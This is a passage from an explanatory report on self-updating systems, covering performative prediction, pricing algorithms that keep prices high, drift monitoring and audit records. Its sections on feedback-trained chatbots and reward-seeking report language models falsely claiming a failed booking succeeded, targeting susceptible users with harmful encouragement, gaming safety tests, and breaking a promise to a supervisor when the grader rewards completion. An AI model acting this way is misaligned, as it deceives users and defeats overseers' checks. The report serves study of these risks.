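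Updating can fail to settle if any one of the theorem's assumptions does not hold. Perdomo and colleagues give an example that fits a navigation app forecasting congestion on a shortcut, from 0 for clear to 1 for jammed. If the forecast is 0.5 or more, every driver avoids the shortcut and it stays clear. If the forecast is lower, every driver takes it and it jams. The updates alternate between 0 and 1 forever because no forecast comes true.

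The theorem doesn't generally cover neural networks, because their measures of error lack the required curvature. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that without this curvature a single stable model may not exist, or may be extremely hard to compute, so it looks for a stable mixture of models instead. A 2023 survey, also called *Performative Prediction*, describes a related result for models that learn partly from text or images that earlier versions generated. Retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough.

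An insurer could estimate ε before letting a system update itself by charging two randomly chosen groups different prices. If the groups were charged $400 and $500 and their average costs were $600 and $650, ε would be 0.5. Like the test signals that reveal an aircraft's parameters, this experiment deliberately disturbs what it measures, and some customers would pay more because of it.

Even when repeated updating settles at a stable point, that point need not be the one with the smallest error. Suppose that half of a film service's viewers are fans of a genre. The service predicts that a fan will click on a film with probability 0.5 + θ, and recommends the film more strongly when the prediction is higher. The true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. For the other half of the viewers, each probability is one minus the figure for fans. Repeated updating settles at θ = 0.25, where the service correctly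 predicts that 75 per cent of fans will click.

The average squared error is 0.188 at that point, but it falls to 0.183 at θ = 0.33. The service then predicts that 83 per cent of fans will click, but only 77 per cent do, so the forecast is biased. The error is still smaller because the viewers have become more predictable. Ordinary updating never finds this improvement, because each step treats the data as fixed. An algorithm that compares settings by their results after deployment can find it.

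### The same objective with a different algorithm

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether changing the learning algorithm can have this effect. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in the data caused by an algorithm's own behaviour. They call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the learner does not act on it.

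Their simplest test with rewards uses a learner with one adjustable parameter, the tendency to "defect" rather than "cooperate". The reward depends on the present choice and the previous one:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. The researchers set the learner to count only the current reward, so it should always defect. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour in this test because it represents changing the world now to get a better score later.

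With ordinary gradient-based learning, the learner almost never cooperated. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. Learners that have been cooperating tend to score well because they collect the bonus from their previous choice, so the outer loop copies them. With large populations, cooperation often became the dominant behaviour, although the reward table was the same.

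An outer loop is not always necessary. A Q-learning algorithm, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each choice, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of the five runs shown. It chose at random only one time in ten, so cooperation usually followed cooperation, and the bonus raised the estimated value of cooperating.

The researchers also simulated a news service. Each time it put an article at the top of the page, readers became more interested in that topic, and those who disliked the article came back less often. The recommender was scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary learning, and also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Because the simulation builds in some shift for any algorithm, the fair comparison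 is at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused more shift than ordinary learning above 60 per cent accuracy, and less at low accuracy.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner benefits from whatever it changed. This reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level in most versions of the simple test, but it did not work well in the news simulation.

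A company adds a similar outer loop when it runs several versions of a product on live users and keeps the best performer. If users stay with one version for weeks, that version can perform better because of changes it has caused in them. Assigning users to a version at random for each request would spread that gain across all the versions. Reviewing each version's update rule would not reveal the difference between these two ways of assigning users, because the selection happens outside the rule.

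### Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

Competitors can also be part of the world that an adaptive system influences. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms whose prices came from separate Q-learning algorithms. Each algorithm saw both firms' last prices and chose one of 15 prices for the next period. With 225 possible pairs of last prices, it had a table of 3,375 values, one for each choice in each situation. After every period it revised one of them:

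new value = 0.85 × old value + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best value in the next situation)

If the old value is 5, the profit is 0.3 and the best value in the next situation is 5.2, the new value is 5.036. The algorithm normally picks the price with the highest value, but it also experiments with random prices. The chance of experimenting in a given period is 67 per cent after 100,000 periods and about 2 per cent after a million. The table's size, the update rule and the objective (the firm's own long-run profit) never change.

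The product costs 1 to make. Firms that ignored the future would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist would charge about 1.9. Calvano and colleagues measured the profit gain on a scale where 0 per cent is the competitive profit and 100 per cent is the monopoly profit. The gain averaged 85 per cent over 1,000 simulations and stayed between 70 and 90 per cent across a wide range of learning and experimentation rates. It was 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four. The algorithms had no instructions to cooperate and could communicate only through prices.

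To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period after learning had finished. The other algorithm typically responded by cutting its own price 13 per cent, from the shared price of 1.78 to about 1.54. Both then raised their prices gradually, usually returning to the old level within five to seven periods. The other algorithm's response made the original cut unprofitable more than 95 per cent of the time. Algorithms that could not remember past prices, or that gave the future little weight, made only modest gains. The high prices therefore seem to depend on what the algorithms learned about each other's responses.

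Anyone who inspected the software before the firms switched it on would find no rule for punishing a rival, because that rule exists only in the learned table. Testing one learned table against a rival with a constant price might not reveal the rule either, so the test has to include a sudden price cut by the rival.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Stations there have to report price changes as they happen, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, 2024) could study the software's effect on margins. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. According to a summary with the same title by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), a station counted as an adopter if at least two of four signs, such as the number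 of price changes a day and the speed of response to rivals, shifted within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test.

Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether each station would, reasoning that headquarters' decisions do not depend on one station's circumstances. They estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40 per cent.

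Better demand forecasts do not easily explain that pattern, because they should also help a station that has no rivals or is the only adopter. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) reported that margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted, as one would expect if the algorithms were learning. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. The draft's estimate of the average effect of adoption was 9 per cent, compared with 15 per cent in the later version. Its estimate for two-station markets where both adopted was 38 per cent, close to the later figure.

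The study gives stronger evidence for an effect on competition than for the mechanism behind it. The researchers did not see the algorithms, and a simple rule to match every price cut would produce some of the same behaviour. Stations could also have bought the same software from one supplier. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the companies.

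### How far the simulations apply

The algorithms in Calvano and colleagues' simulations took an average of 850,000 periods to learn at mid-range settings. If a period is an hour, roughly the average interval between price changes at the German stations, learning would take 97 years. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique of this research, concludes that Q-learning algorithms learn to collude too slowly to matter to a firm. It adds that the simulated firms all use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same time, although another pricing rule would earn them more. It argues that such close coordination would suggest an explicit cartel agreement.

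Newer algorithms weaken the objection about time. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used neural networks that learn about neighbouring prices from each observation instead of filling in a table one cell at a time. The networks could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years at one price an hour. Punishments made price cuts unprofitable in 36 per cent of simulations. Six years is still longer than the year or two in Germany, and Frick also gave both firms the same algorithm in an unchanging market.

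Firms could shorten the wait by training the software on past data or in a simulator, as the suppliers to petrol stations do with historical prices. But in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) cite a study in which collusion broke down when the algorithms moved from their training environment to a different market. They also cite work in which enough random experimentation prevented collusion, and they find little evidence that firms use Q-learning.

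Researchers disagree about the punishments too. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) repeats the forced price cut and suggests that the algorithms may simply have learned to return to their usual price after any shock. But Calvano and colleagues found that after a small forced cut, both algorithms priced even lower than the cut before coming back, which they would have no reason to do if they were only returning to their usual price. Punishment may also be unnecessary for high prices. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) cites cases in which Q-learners too simple to learn any punishment still arrived at high prices through errors in their estimates.

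The distinction matters in competition law, which generally requires an agreement, and to economists, who reserve the word "collusion" for prices sustained by rewards and punishments. It matters less to someone approving a pricing system, since customers pay more in either case. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which studies markets where language models set prices, calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices in real markets "substantial" but treats the cause as disputed. The simulations show that a profit objective can raise prices without anyone intending it, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens or how long it takes.

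### Language models trained on user feedback

A chatbot can influence the people who rate it more directly than a pricing algorithm can influence a rival. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version and trained it on the ratings.

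In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the tool, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. Within a few rounds, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In a therapy setting, where users gave good ratings when the model supported whatever they wanted to do, it learned to encourage drug use and violence. In every round, the objective was to get better ratings from users, which a product team might approve.

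All the users in these first experiments rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Even when only 2 per cent were susceptible, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations from such a model would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing no susceptible users. However, the simulation made these users fairly easy to recognise, because the background text hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

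Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests, which made the model look safer than it was. Using other language models to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in some cases the model learned subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

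### Learning what the grader rewards

In those experiments, the trained behaviour was visibly bad. But a model may also behave well because it expects a reward for it, and it will then look the same as a model that does what its developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model that behaves well for the reward reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave differently only when the grader, the process that scores the model's outputs, rewards something the developer does not want.

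To measure how reward-seeking a model was, researchers trained two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The more the copies' behaviour differed in line with what each had been taught the grader rewards, the more reward-seeking the model was.

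| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards completing the task | Broke it after reading that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

These versions came from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so they are not the model OpenAI released. The late version broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as after, which suggests that it already acted as if the grader gave more weight to finishing the task than to keeping the promise. Across 14 coding tests, preference for the grader over users and developers also rose on average during training, although the trend varied by test.

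Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow with more training because aiming for what the grader rewards works in many different tasks. They also warn that training on a wider range of tasks may not remove it, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward can score as well as one that does what its developer intends.

Both sets of experiments studied training, not products that update themselves in service. The manipulation result would apply most directly to such products, because its training rounds resemble Cursor's release cycle for its coding assistant Composer, which also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. For the result to apply, users' reactions must determine the updates, the model must be able to influence those reactions without serving the user, and the changes to its weights must last. The effect would probably not develop as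 fast as it did in the experiments, because Williams and colleagues used users' reactions as the only source of reward and ran no tests before each new version.

The results on reward-seeking carry over less directly. A few hours of updates involve much less training than a full training run, and nobody has shown that they create a tendency to seek reward. But a model could already have that tendency when it is approved, and behave well in every frozen-parameter test because it predicts that testers will reward good behaviour. It would then learn from updates in service what a different grader rewards.

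### Poisoned feedback

Some people deliberately give a system false feedback, which is called poisoning. The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. Some of these posts were only words that users had asked Tay to repeat, so the episode is better evidence of the danger of exposing a system to hostile users than of what Tay's parameters learned.

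An attacker can exploit an adaptive threshold without touching the software. The guarantee of adaptive conformal inference covers only reported errors. Suppose a payment company aims for an error rate of 10 per cent and learns of errors from complaints. If fraudsters control the accounts on both sides of a payment, nobody complains. If half of all errors go unreported, the reported rate still approaches 10 per cent, but the true rate approaches 20 per cent. False complaints instead make the system so cautious that it sends human reviewers more cases than they can check.

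The same arithmetic applies to Cursor's simplified reward for code suggestions, under which showing a suggestion raises the expected reward if users accept it more than 25 per cent of the time. If a tenth of the responses came from accounts that accept everything, suggestions that real users accept only 17 per cent of the time would reach that threshold. The model would become more distracting while its recorded acceptance rate looked normal.

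People can also game a system by changing its inputs, without lying about outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues describe applicants who close credit lines because a bank's model treats open ones as a sign of risk, although closing them doesn't change the chance of default. The more weight the model gives to a feature, the more applicants gain by changing it. Calvano and colleagues found that a rival could gain very little by exploiting their pricing algorithms once learning was complete, but they left open whether a rival could exploit them during learning, and a system that adapts continually is always learning.

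Operators can limit how far any one account moves the parameters and can check a random sample of outcomes themselves. The sample has to come from a source that an attacker cannot influence, because otherwise a campaign of false ratings can produce the same data as a real change in users' tastes.

### Why narrow controllers are less exposed

A designer of heating controllers could reply that very little of this applies to a valve. The controller has two adjustable numbers and a thermometer. It cannot tell one occupant from another, remember a rival's last move or get a better reading without changing the temperature. The theory of performative prediction supports this reply. If the data do not depend on θ, then ε is zero, and the stable point, the best point and the ordinary solution are all the same. The controller does change the temperature, but its gains have to suit the size of the room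 and the laws of heat flow, which it does not change.

This protection comes more from the physical error signal than from the small number of parameters, because the plant has no interests and does not learn. Krueger and colleagues' learner had only one parameter and still took up the unwanted behaviour, and even very simple pricing algorithms can end up setting high prices.

An insulin pump is a less clear case, although its sensor is also physical. Omnipod 5 learns from past insulin doses, including some that it set itself. Wearers also respond to the pump. For example, an iLet wearer who wanted larger doses could announce ordinary meals as "more", and the algorithm would then adapt to mislabelled meals. Glucose readings would correct some of the resulting error, whereas a thumbs up would not do the same for a chatbot.

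Heating controllers can also affect one another. If two controllers share a hot water supply, opening one valve reduces the flow through the other, so each controller is part of the system that the other controls. The data each one learns from then depend on the other's gains, which may also be adapting.

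## Detecting slow deterioration and tracing decisions to their settings

A system can also get worse without any feedback loop, through a series of changes that are each small enough to pass a test. Runtime monitors that act within seconds are of little use because no single moment looks abnormal. To find the decline, the developer has to compare the system with a baseline over weeks or months, and the result depends on which baseline they choose.

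### Ten small losses

As in the example of Cursor's frequent releases, small losses can add up if a developer compares each update only with the version before it (a rolling baseline). Suppose a diagnostic model is right 90 per cent of the time, and an update may lose no more than one percentage point. Ten updates that each lose one point will all pass, and accuracy will fall to 80 per cent. If the developer instead compares each update with the original version (a fixed baseline), the first update passes at 89 per cent and the second fails at 88.

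A fixed baseline has a different weakness because it doesn't protect later gains. If five updates raise accuracy to 95 per cent, a sixth that lowers it to 89 still passes as long as 89 meets the baseline. Comparing each update with every version approved so far prevents both kinds of loss.

| An update must come within one point of | Accuracy after ten proposed losses of one point | Accuracy after five gains of one point, then a proposed fall to 89% |
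|---|---|---|
| The last version | 80% | 95% |
| The original version | 89% | 89% |
| Every approved version | 89% | 95% |

These figures assume that the developer can measure accuracy exactly. On a test of 1,000 cases, a model whose true accuracy is 88 per cent has about a 17 per cent chance of scoring the 89 per cent needed to pass. If a developer submits ten such models, each tested on new cases, there is about an 85 per cent chance that at least one will pass.

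### Bio-creep

Drug regulators have a similar problem when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one. After several rounds, the newest drug may be clearly worse than the first, a decline statisticians call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether this would also happen if medical software could update itself under a procedure agreed in advance.

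The simulated models classified patients as sick or healthy. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that a model classifies correctly, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it classifies correctly. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five points and at least one rose. In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsened alternated from one proposal to the next. In another, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of worsening and ten of improvement.

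| Policy | Gradual decline: updates approved | Gradual decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: updates approved | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | – | – | 98 | 71.1% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 8.9 | 71.5% | 2.7 | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 1.2 | 77.9% | 42.4 | 74.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions, with a limit on errors | 1.0 | 77.8% | 1.9 | 79.9% |

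The figures are averages over 50 runs. With the rolling baseline, sensitivity fell by about seven points in the first simulation, and specificity fell by a similar amount. In the second, the fixed baseline did badly. Once the models had improved, almost any later version was acceptable compared with the weak original, so the policy approved 42 updates, many of them worse than the versions they replaced.

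The policy in the last row tests each candidate against the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. It limits the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 rounds to 0.2 by giving the tests a shared allowance for error. Each new candidate uses part of the allowance, which becomes available again when that candidate's tests are more than 15 rounds old. Without this 15-round window, the allowance would run out and the policy would stop approving candidates.

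This cautious policy delays good updates. When the developer kept retraining on a growing dataset, sensitivity over the whole period averaged 92.2 per cent if every update went through, 82.5 per cent under the policy, and 57.4 per cent with no updates.

The error limit also depends on a stable patient population. When the models' ranking kept changing, the cautious policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for the model that never changed, because bad updates looked good at times. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), points out that such limits hold only if the data come from one unchanging distribution. This is a serious restriction, since changing conditions are a main reason to adapt. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years,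 with automatic approvals in between.

Sometimes the test has to change as well. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service agent whose weights improve in repeated rounds. For each round, the software builds a simulation test from the company's current policies and then freezes it, so every candidate in that round is tested on the same rules. An old test would reward the agent for following a refund policy that no longer exists. But changing the test means that scores from different months aren't directly comparable, so a developer who wants to see a trend also needs a fixed set of questions.

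### Adding up small excesses

Between updates, or when a system adapts without separate releases, the developer can watch the stream of errors. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far errors exceed a reference level. Suppose that the approved system makes 10 errors per 100 decisions and the operator wants to know if the rate rises to about 14. The reference level is halfway between, at 12, and after each batch of 100 decisions

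new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + errors − 12)

The chart raises an alarm when the total is above 11.

| Batch | Errors | Old total + errors − 12 | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | 15 | 12 | 12, alarm |

A simpler rule, which raises an alarm when a single batch has 20 or more errors, would not have raised one for any batch in the table. Both this rule and the CUSUM chart give a false alarm roughly once in 500 batches while the true error rate is 10 per cent. If the rate rises to 14 per cent, the CUSUM chart takes about 6 batches on average to detect it, and the single-batch rule takes about 16. Because the CUSUM total cannot fall below zero, a long good period cannot lower it far enough to hide a later decline.

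It is harder to choose an alarm limit for a model that keeps learning. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) developed a CUSUM chart for medical models that may change while the chart is running. Their software simulates many histories in which the model stays accurate, and keeps adjusting the limit so that only a set share of them, here 10 per cent, would raise a false alarm. The calculation is valid only if the operator uses different patients to update the model and to monitor it.

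In simulations with no real change, a simple retrained model triggered false alarms at about the intended rate. A more complex model built from decision trees triggered them in 19 per cent of runs because its updates did not always keep the predicted risks accurate.

When the relationship between patients' characteristics and their outcomes did change, retraining delayed the alarm. The median delay was 80 patients after a large change. After a small one, fewer than half of the runs raised an alarm, because retraining often corrected the model before the chart had accumulated enough evidence. Feng and colleagues describe this as a competition between monitoring and updating. The absence of an alarm can therefore mean that adaptation worked, but some patients may have received poor predictions before the model was corrected.

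### Recalibration with a guarantee

A developer can also restrict the updates so that they cannot do much worse than the original model on average. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, left the original model frozen and adapted a small formula that corrects its output:

corrected log-odds = θ₀ + θ₁ × original log-odds

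The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). With θ₀ at 0 and θ₁ at 1, the predicted risk stays the same. With θ₀ at −0.5 and θ₁ still at 1, an original risk of 20 per cent becomes 13 per cent. After each patient's outcome, the method updates both parameters using Bayes' theorem. The first updates are small because the method starts by assigning high probability to values near the original settings.

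The guarantee concerns the average loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what actually happened. Apart from constant factors, the corrected model's average loss can exceed the frozen model's by at most

(d/T) × ln(1 + T/d)

where d is the number of adjustable parameters and T the number of patients. With two parameters, going from 500 patients to 5,000 makes this about seven times smaller. The bound holds for any sequence of patients, even one that an adversary picks. But it grows with d, so it would say little about a model that adapts thousands of parameters.

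Feng and colleagues tested the method for predicting chronic obstructive pulmonary disease on 108,002 hospital admissions from 2012 to 2020. Their index of calibration error, which is zero when predicted risks match observed rates, averaged 1.53 for the frozen model and 0.69 with the correction. A variant that allows for occasional changes in the data lowered it to 0.45.

They also combined the frozen model with one refitted at regular intervals on all earlier patients. The combination ranked patients about as well as the refitted model alone and predicted their risks more accurately. In a simulation where the refitted model suddenly became unreliable, the formula reduced that model's weight and performance recovered.

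As with adaptive thresholds, a good average can hide bad weeks or a subgroup that does worse than before. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) argues for reporting calibration error over time, including the length and severity of each unstable period.

Being no worse than the original is also a weak guarantee if the original is failing. In one simulation, the frozen model began with an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one) of 0.85. As conditions changed, it averaged 0.803 over the period, while the corrected version averaged 0.819. Adaptation helped, but the system was still worse than on the day of approval. A developer therefore needs to compare the adapted system both with the original version on current data and with a fixed level of performance. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives a rule for the second comparison, under which an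 alarm sounds when performance drops more than a set amount below its value on the original validation data.

### When outcomes arrive late or not at all

All of these methods depend on knowing whether each prediction was right. GRAIL, which is developing a blood test for cancer, checks each result against whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months. If such a test updated itself every month, it would go through 30 versions before all the outcomes for its first month were known.

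Operators can watch substitutes in the meantime, such as the model's own confidence, but a model can be confidently wrong. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that a common method of estimating performance from confidence typically gives estimates that are too high when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, which is when operators most need a warning.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents an alarm for image classifiers that adapt in service without seeing the right answers. The alarm compares the adapting model's estimated average error with a fixed baseline, the original model's measured error on its original data. It estimates the adapting model's error from how often that model is very uncertain. Some adaptation methods make a model more confident whether or not it is more accurate, so after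 each update the software uses 1,000 stored, labelled images to recalculate what counts as very uncertain.

On heavily corrupted images, the alarm sounded within 25 steps for all four adaptation methods tested, and it did not sound on unchanged images. It also detected a model that had adapted too fast and put every image in the same category. For methods that change only the last layer, uncertainty was a poor signal, and the alarm failed under severe changes until the researchers replaced uncertainty with a different signal. Checking that a signal is suitable still requires knowing the correct answers for some inputs from live use.

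The alarm also tracks the average since the start, which makes it slow to react after a long good period. If the error rate is 10 per cent for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 30 per cent, the average takes another 333 steps to pass 15 per cent. A long good period doesn't delay a CUSUM chart in this way, but the chart requires a measured or estimated error for each batch.

### When prevention looks like error

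In medicine, even prompt outcome data can be misleading, because treatment changes the outcome. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40 per cent risk, if untreated, of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 30 per cent, and treatment halves the risk. Only 20 of the patients go into shock, so the model's prediction looks twice as high as it should be. An automatic update lowers the prediction for such patients to 20 per cent, doctors stop treating them, and 40 of the next 100 go into shock.

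Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe how a model can be a victim of its own success, since the models that lead to the most effective treatment may look the least accurate afterwards. They also describe the reverse case, in which a model gives certain transplant patients a 9 per cent chance of survival, so the hospital denies them a life-saving machine. The patients die, and retraining lowers the estimate to zero.

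Vaid and colleagues simulated such effects in intensive care. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicts deaths lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity after a single retraining on data that its own use had changed. When the simulation ran it alongside a model for kidney injury, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 per cent. A chart that monitors one model can therefore raise an alarm because of another model's effects.

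One remedy is to monitor only patients who received no extra treatment. Feng and colleagues showed that this can work if, among patients with the same prediction, the doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to the risk without treatment, or if it is related but the resulting bias stays constant. It works poorly when doctors trust the model too much. If they treat nearly everyone whose predicted risk is above 50 per cent, there are almost no untreated patients in whom to detect a change that mainly affects those at high risk. In the simulations, such changes took much longer to detect.

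Where it is ethical, a hospital can withhold the model's recommendation for a few randomly chosen patients, much as a lender can approve a few applicants below its cut-off. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) compares patients just above the treatment threshold with those just below it instead of randomising. If the model and threshold both change, this analysis needs the predicted risk and threshold that applied to each patient at the time, which can be recovered later only if the system recorded them.

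### Ten thousand versions

Two hospitals that buy the same self-adjusting model may soon have different models. Their copies can give different answers to the same input while carrying the same version number. In *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, Hatherley and Sparrow (2022) distinguish change over time from differences between copies at the same moment. They argue that people discussing adaptive systems have underestimated the differences between copies, and that regulators may need to monitor every copy.

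A few failing devices barely change a fleet's average error rate. If 10 of 10,000 devices drift from a 10 per cent error rate to 50 per cent, the average rises by only 0.04 percentage points. A separate CUSUM chart for each device would detect the drift, but if each chart gave one false alarm per 500 batches, 10,000 charts would produce about 20 false alarms each time every device completed a batch. The operator can raise the alarm limit, which delays real alarms, or automatically check whether a suspect device does better with its original settings.

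Another option is federated learning, in which the copies learn from local data but combine the results into one shared model. This keeps the copies identical, so the regulator has only one version to follow. Hatherley and Sparrow point out that it can remove the benefit of fitting a model to local patients, so some groups may get worse care. A shared model also spreads a bad update to every site at once.

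### What a replay needs

To find out why a system made a particular decision, an investigator needs to run it again with the same settings. That requires a record of:

- **Parameter state.** This includes the update rule's internal quantities as well as the parameters. A self-tuning controller's uncertainty P, for example, determines how far the next reading will move the gain.
- **Data.** The record needs the input to the decision and every reading or outcome that the update rule used, in the order in which they arrived.
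- **Code.** The version of the update rule matters, and so do the limits in force and, for a language model, its instructions and tools. In *CARE*, business owners can revise the agent's instructions and tools at any time, which changes its behaviour without changing its weights.
- **Random seed.** This is the starting number for the system's random choices, such as which rejected applicants a lender approves or which word a language model picks.

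The simplest record is a snapshot of the parameters at every change. A snapshot of three gains takes 24 bytes, or 32 with a time stamp, while a snapshot of a billion weights at two bytes each takes 2 gigabytes.

| System | One snapshot | Every five hours for a year | Every second for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gains | 32 bytes | 56 kilobytes | 1 gigabyte |
| A billion weights | 2 gigabytes | 3.5 terabytes | 63,000 terabytes |

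A cheap memory card can hold a controller's complete history. For a model with a billion weights, storing every version is practical at Cursor's pace of one every five hours, but not if the weights change every second. To resume training exactly from a snapshot, the developer also needs the training algorithm's internal state. Adam, a common form of gradient descent, keeps two more numbers for each weight, which typically adds 8 gigabytes to a snapshot of a billion weights.

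A developer can instead store occasional snapshots and all the data in between, then recompute the weights for any moment. This saves space if each update uses little data, but the recomputed weights may not match the originals exactly. Computers round numbers, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting differences can grow over thousands of updates. For a serious decision, saving the weights that were used is therefore safer than relying on recomputing them.

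With a good record, an investigator can also repeat the updates without a suspicious batch of data and see whether the decision changes. For a large network, this test may give the most useful explanation available, since people can learn very little from reading the weights. But the record may contain years of patients' data, so keeping it creates a privacy risk.

### The supervisor's outdated knowledge

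People who supervise a system learn where it tends to fail and concentrate their checks there. An update can make this knowledge wrong even if it improves the system. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 cases, half simple and half complex. The model is right on 98 per cent of the simple cases and 80 per cent of the complex ones, so the reviewer checks only the complex cases and corrects every error there, missing one error among the simple cases. After an update, the model is right on 90 per cent of the simple cases and 96 per cent of the complex ones. Its overall accuracy has risen from 89 to 93 per cent, but a reviewer who still checks only the complex cases now misses five errors.

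Hatherley and Sparrow worry that adaptive medical systems may change faster than clinicians can follow. They base this on known problems with automation, not on a trial of an adaptive system. Clinicians who see too many alerts begin to ignore them, and others rely on automated advice instead of checking for themselves. Feng and colleagues cite research on TREWS, a sepsis warning system, in which how likely clinicians were to engage with an alert depended on their earlier interactions with the system. If the system has changed since then, that experience may mislead them.

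In aircraft, model reference control avoids part of this problem because the pilot can learn the steady response and ignore the changing gains. But good control can also hide how close a gain is to its limit, as in the example of the drifting gain.

An operator can make changes easier to follow by allowing updates only on set dates. The operator can also run last month's cases through this month's settings and show the supervisor every decision that changes. For the reviewer above, that list would include simple cases that the model used to get right.

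### Who answers for a value nobody chose

Suppose a hospital's alarm threshold rises overnight from 0.55 to 0.62, and the next morning the alarm fails to sound for a patient whose score is 0.60. The system set the new threshold automatically, but people chose the update rule, the range in which the threshold could move, the data the rule learned from, and who would watch the results.

The record can show which of these choices mattered. If the rule worked as designed on sound data and 0.62 lay within the approved range, then the manufacturer and whoever approved the range had accepted that value in advance. If the hospital had recorded the wrong outcomes for hundreds of patients, it bears much of the responsibility. If a monitoring chart had raised an alarm a week earlier, investigators would need to find out who received it and why they left the system running. A nurse who could not have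 known that the threshold had moved bears little responsibility.

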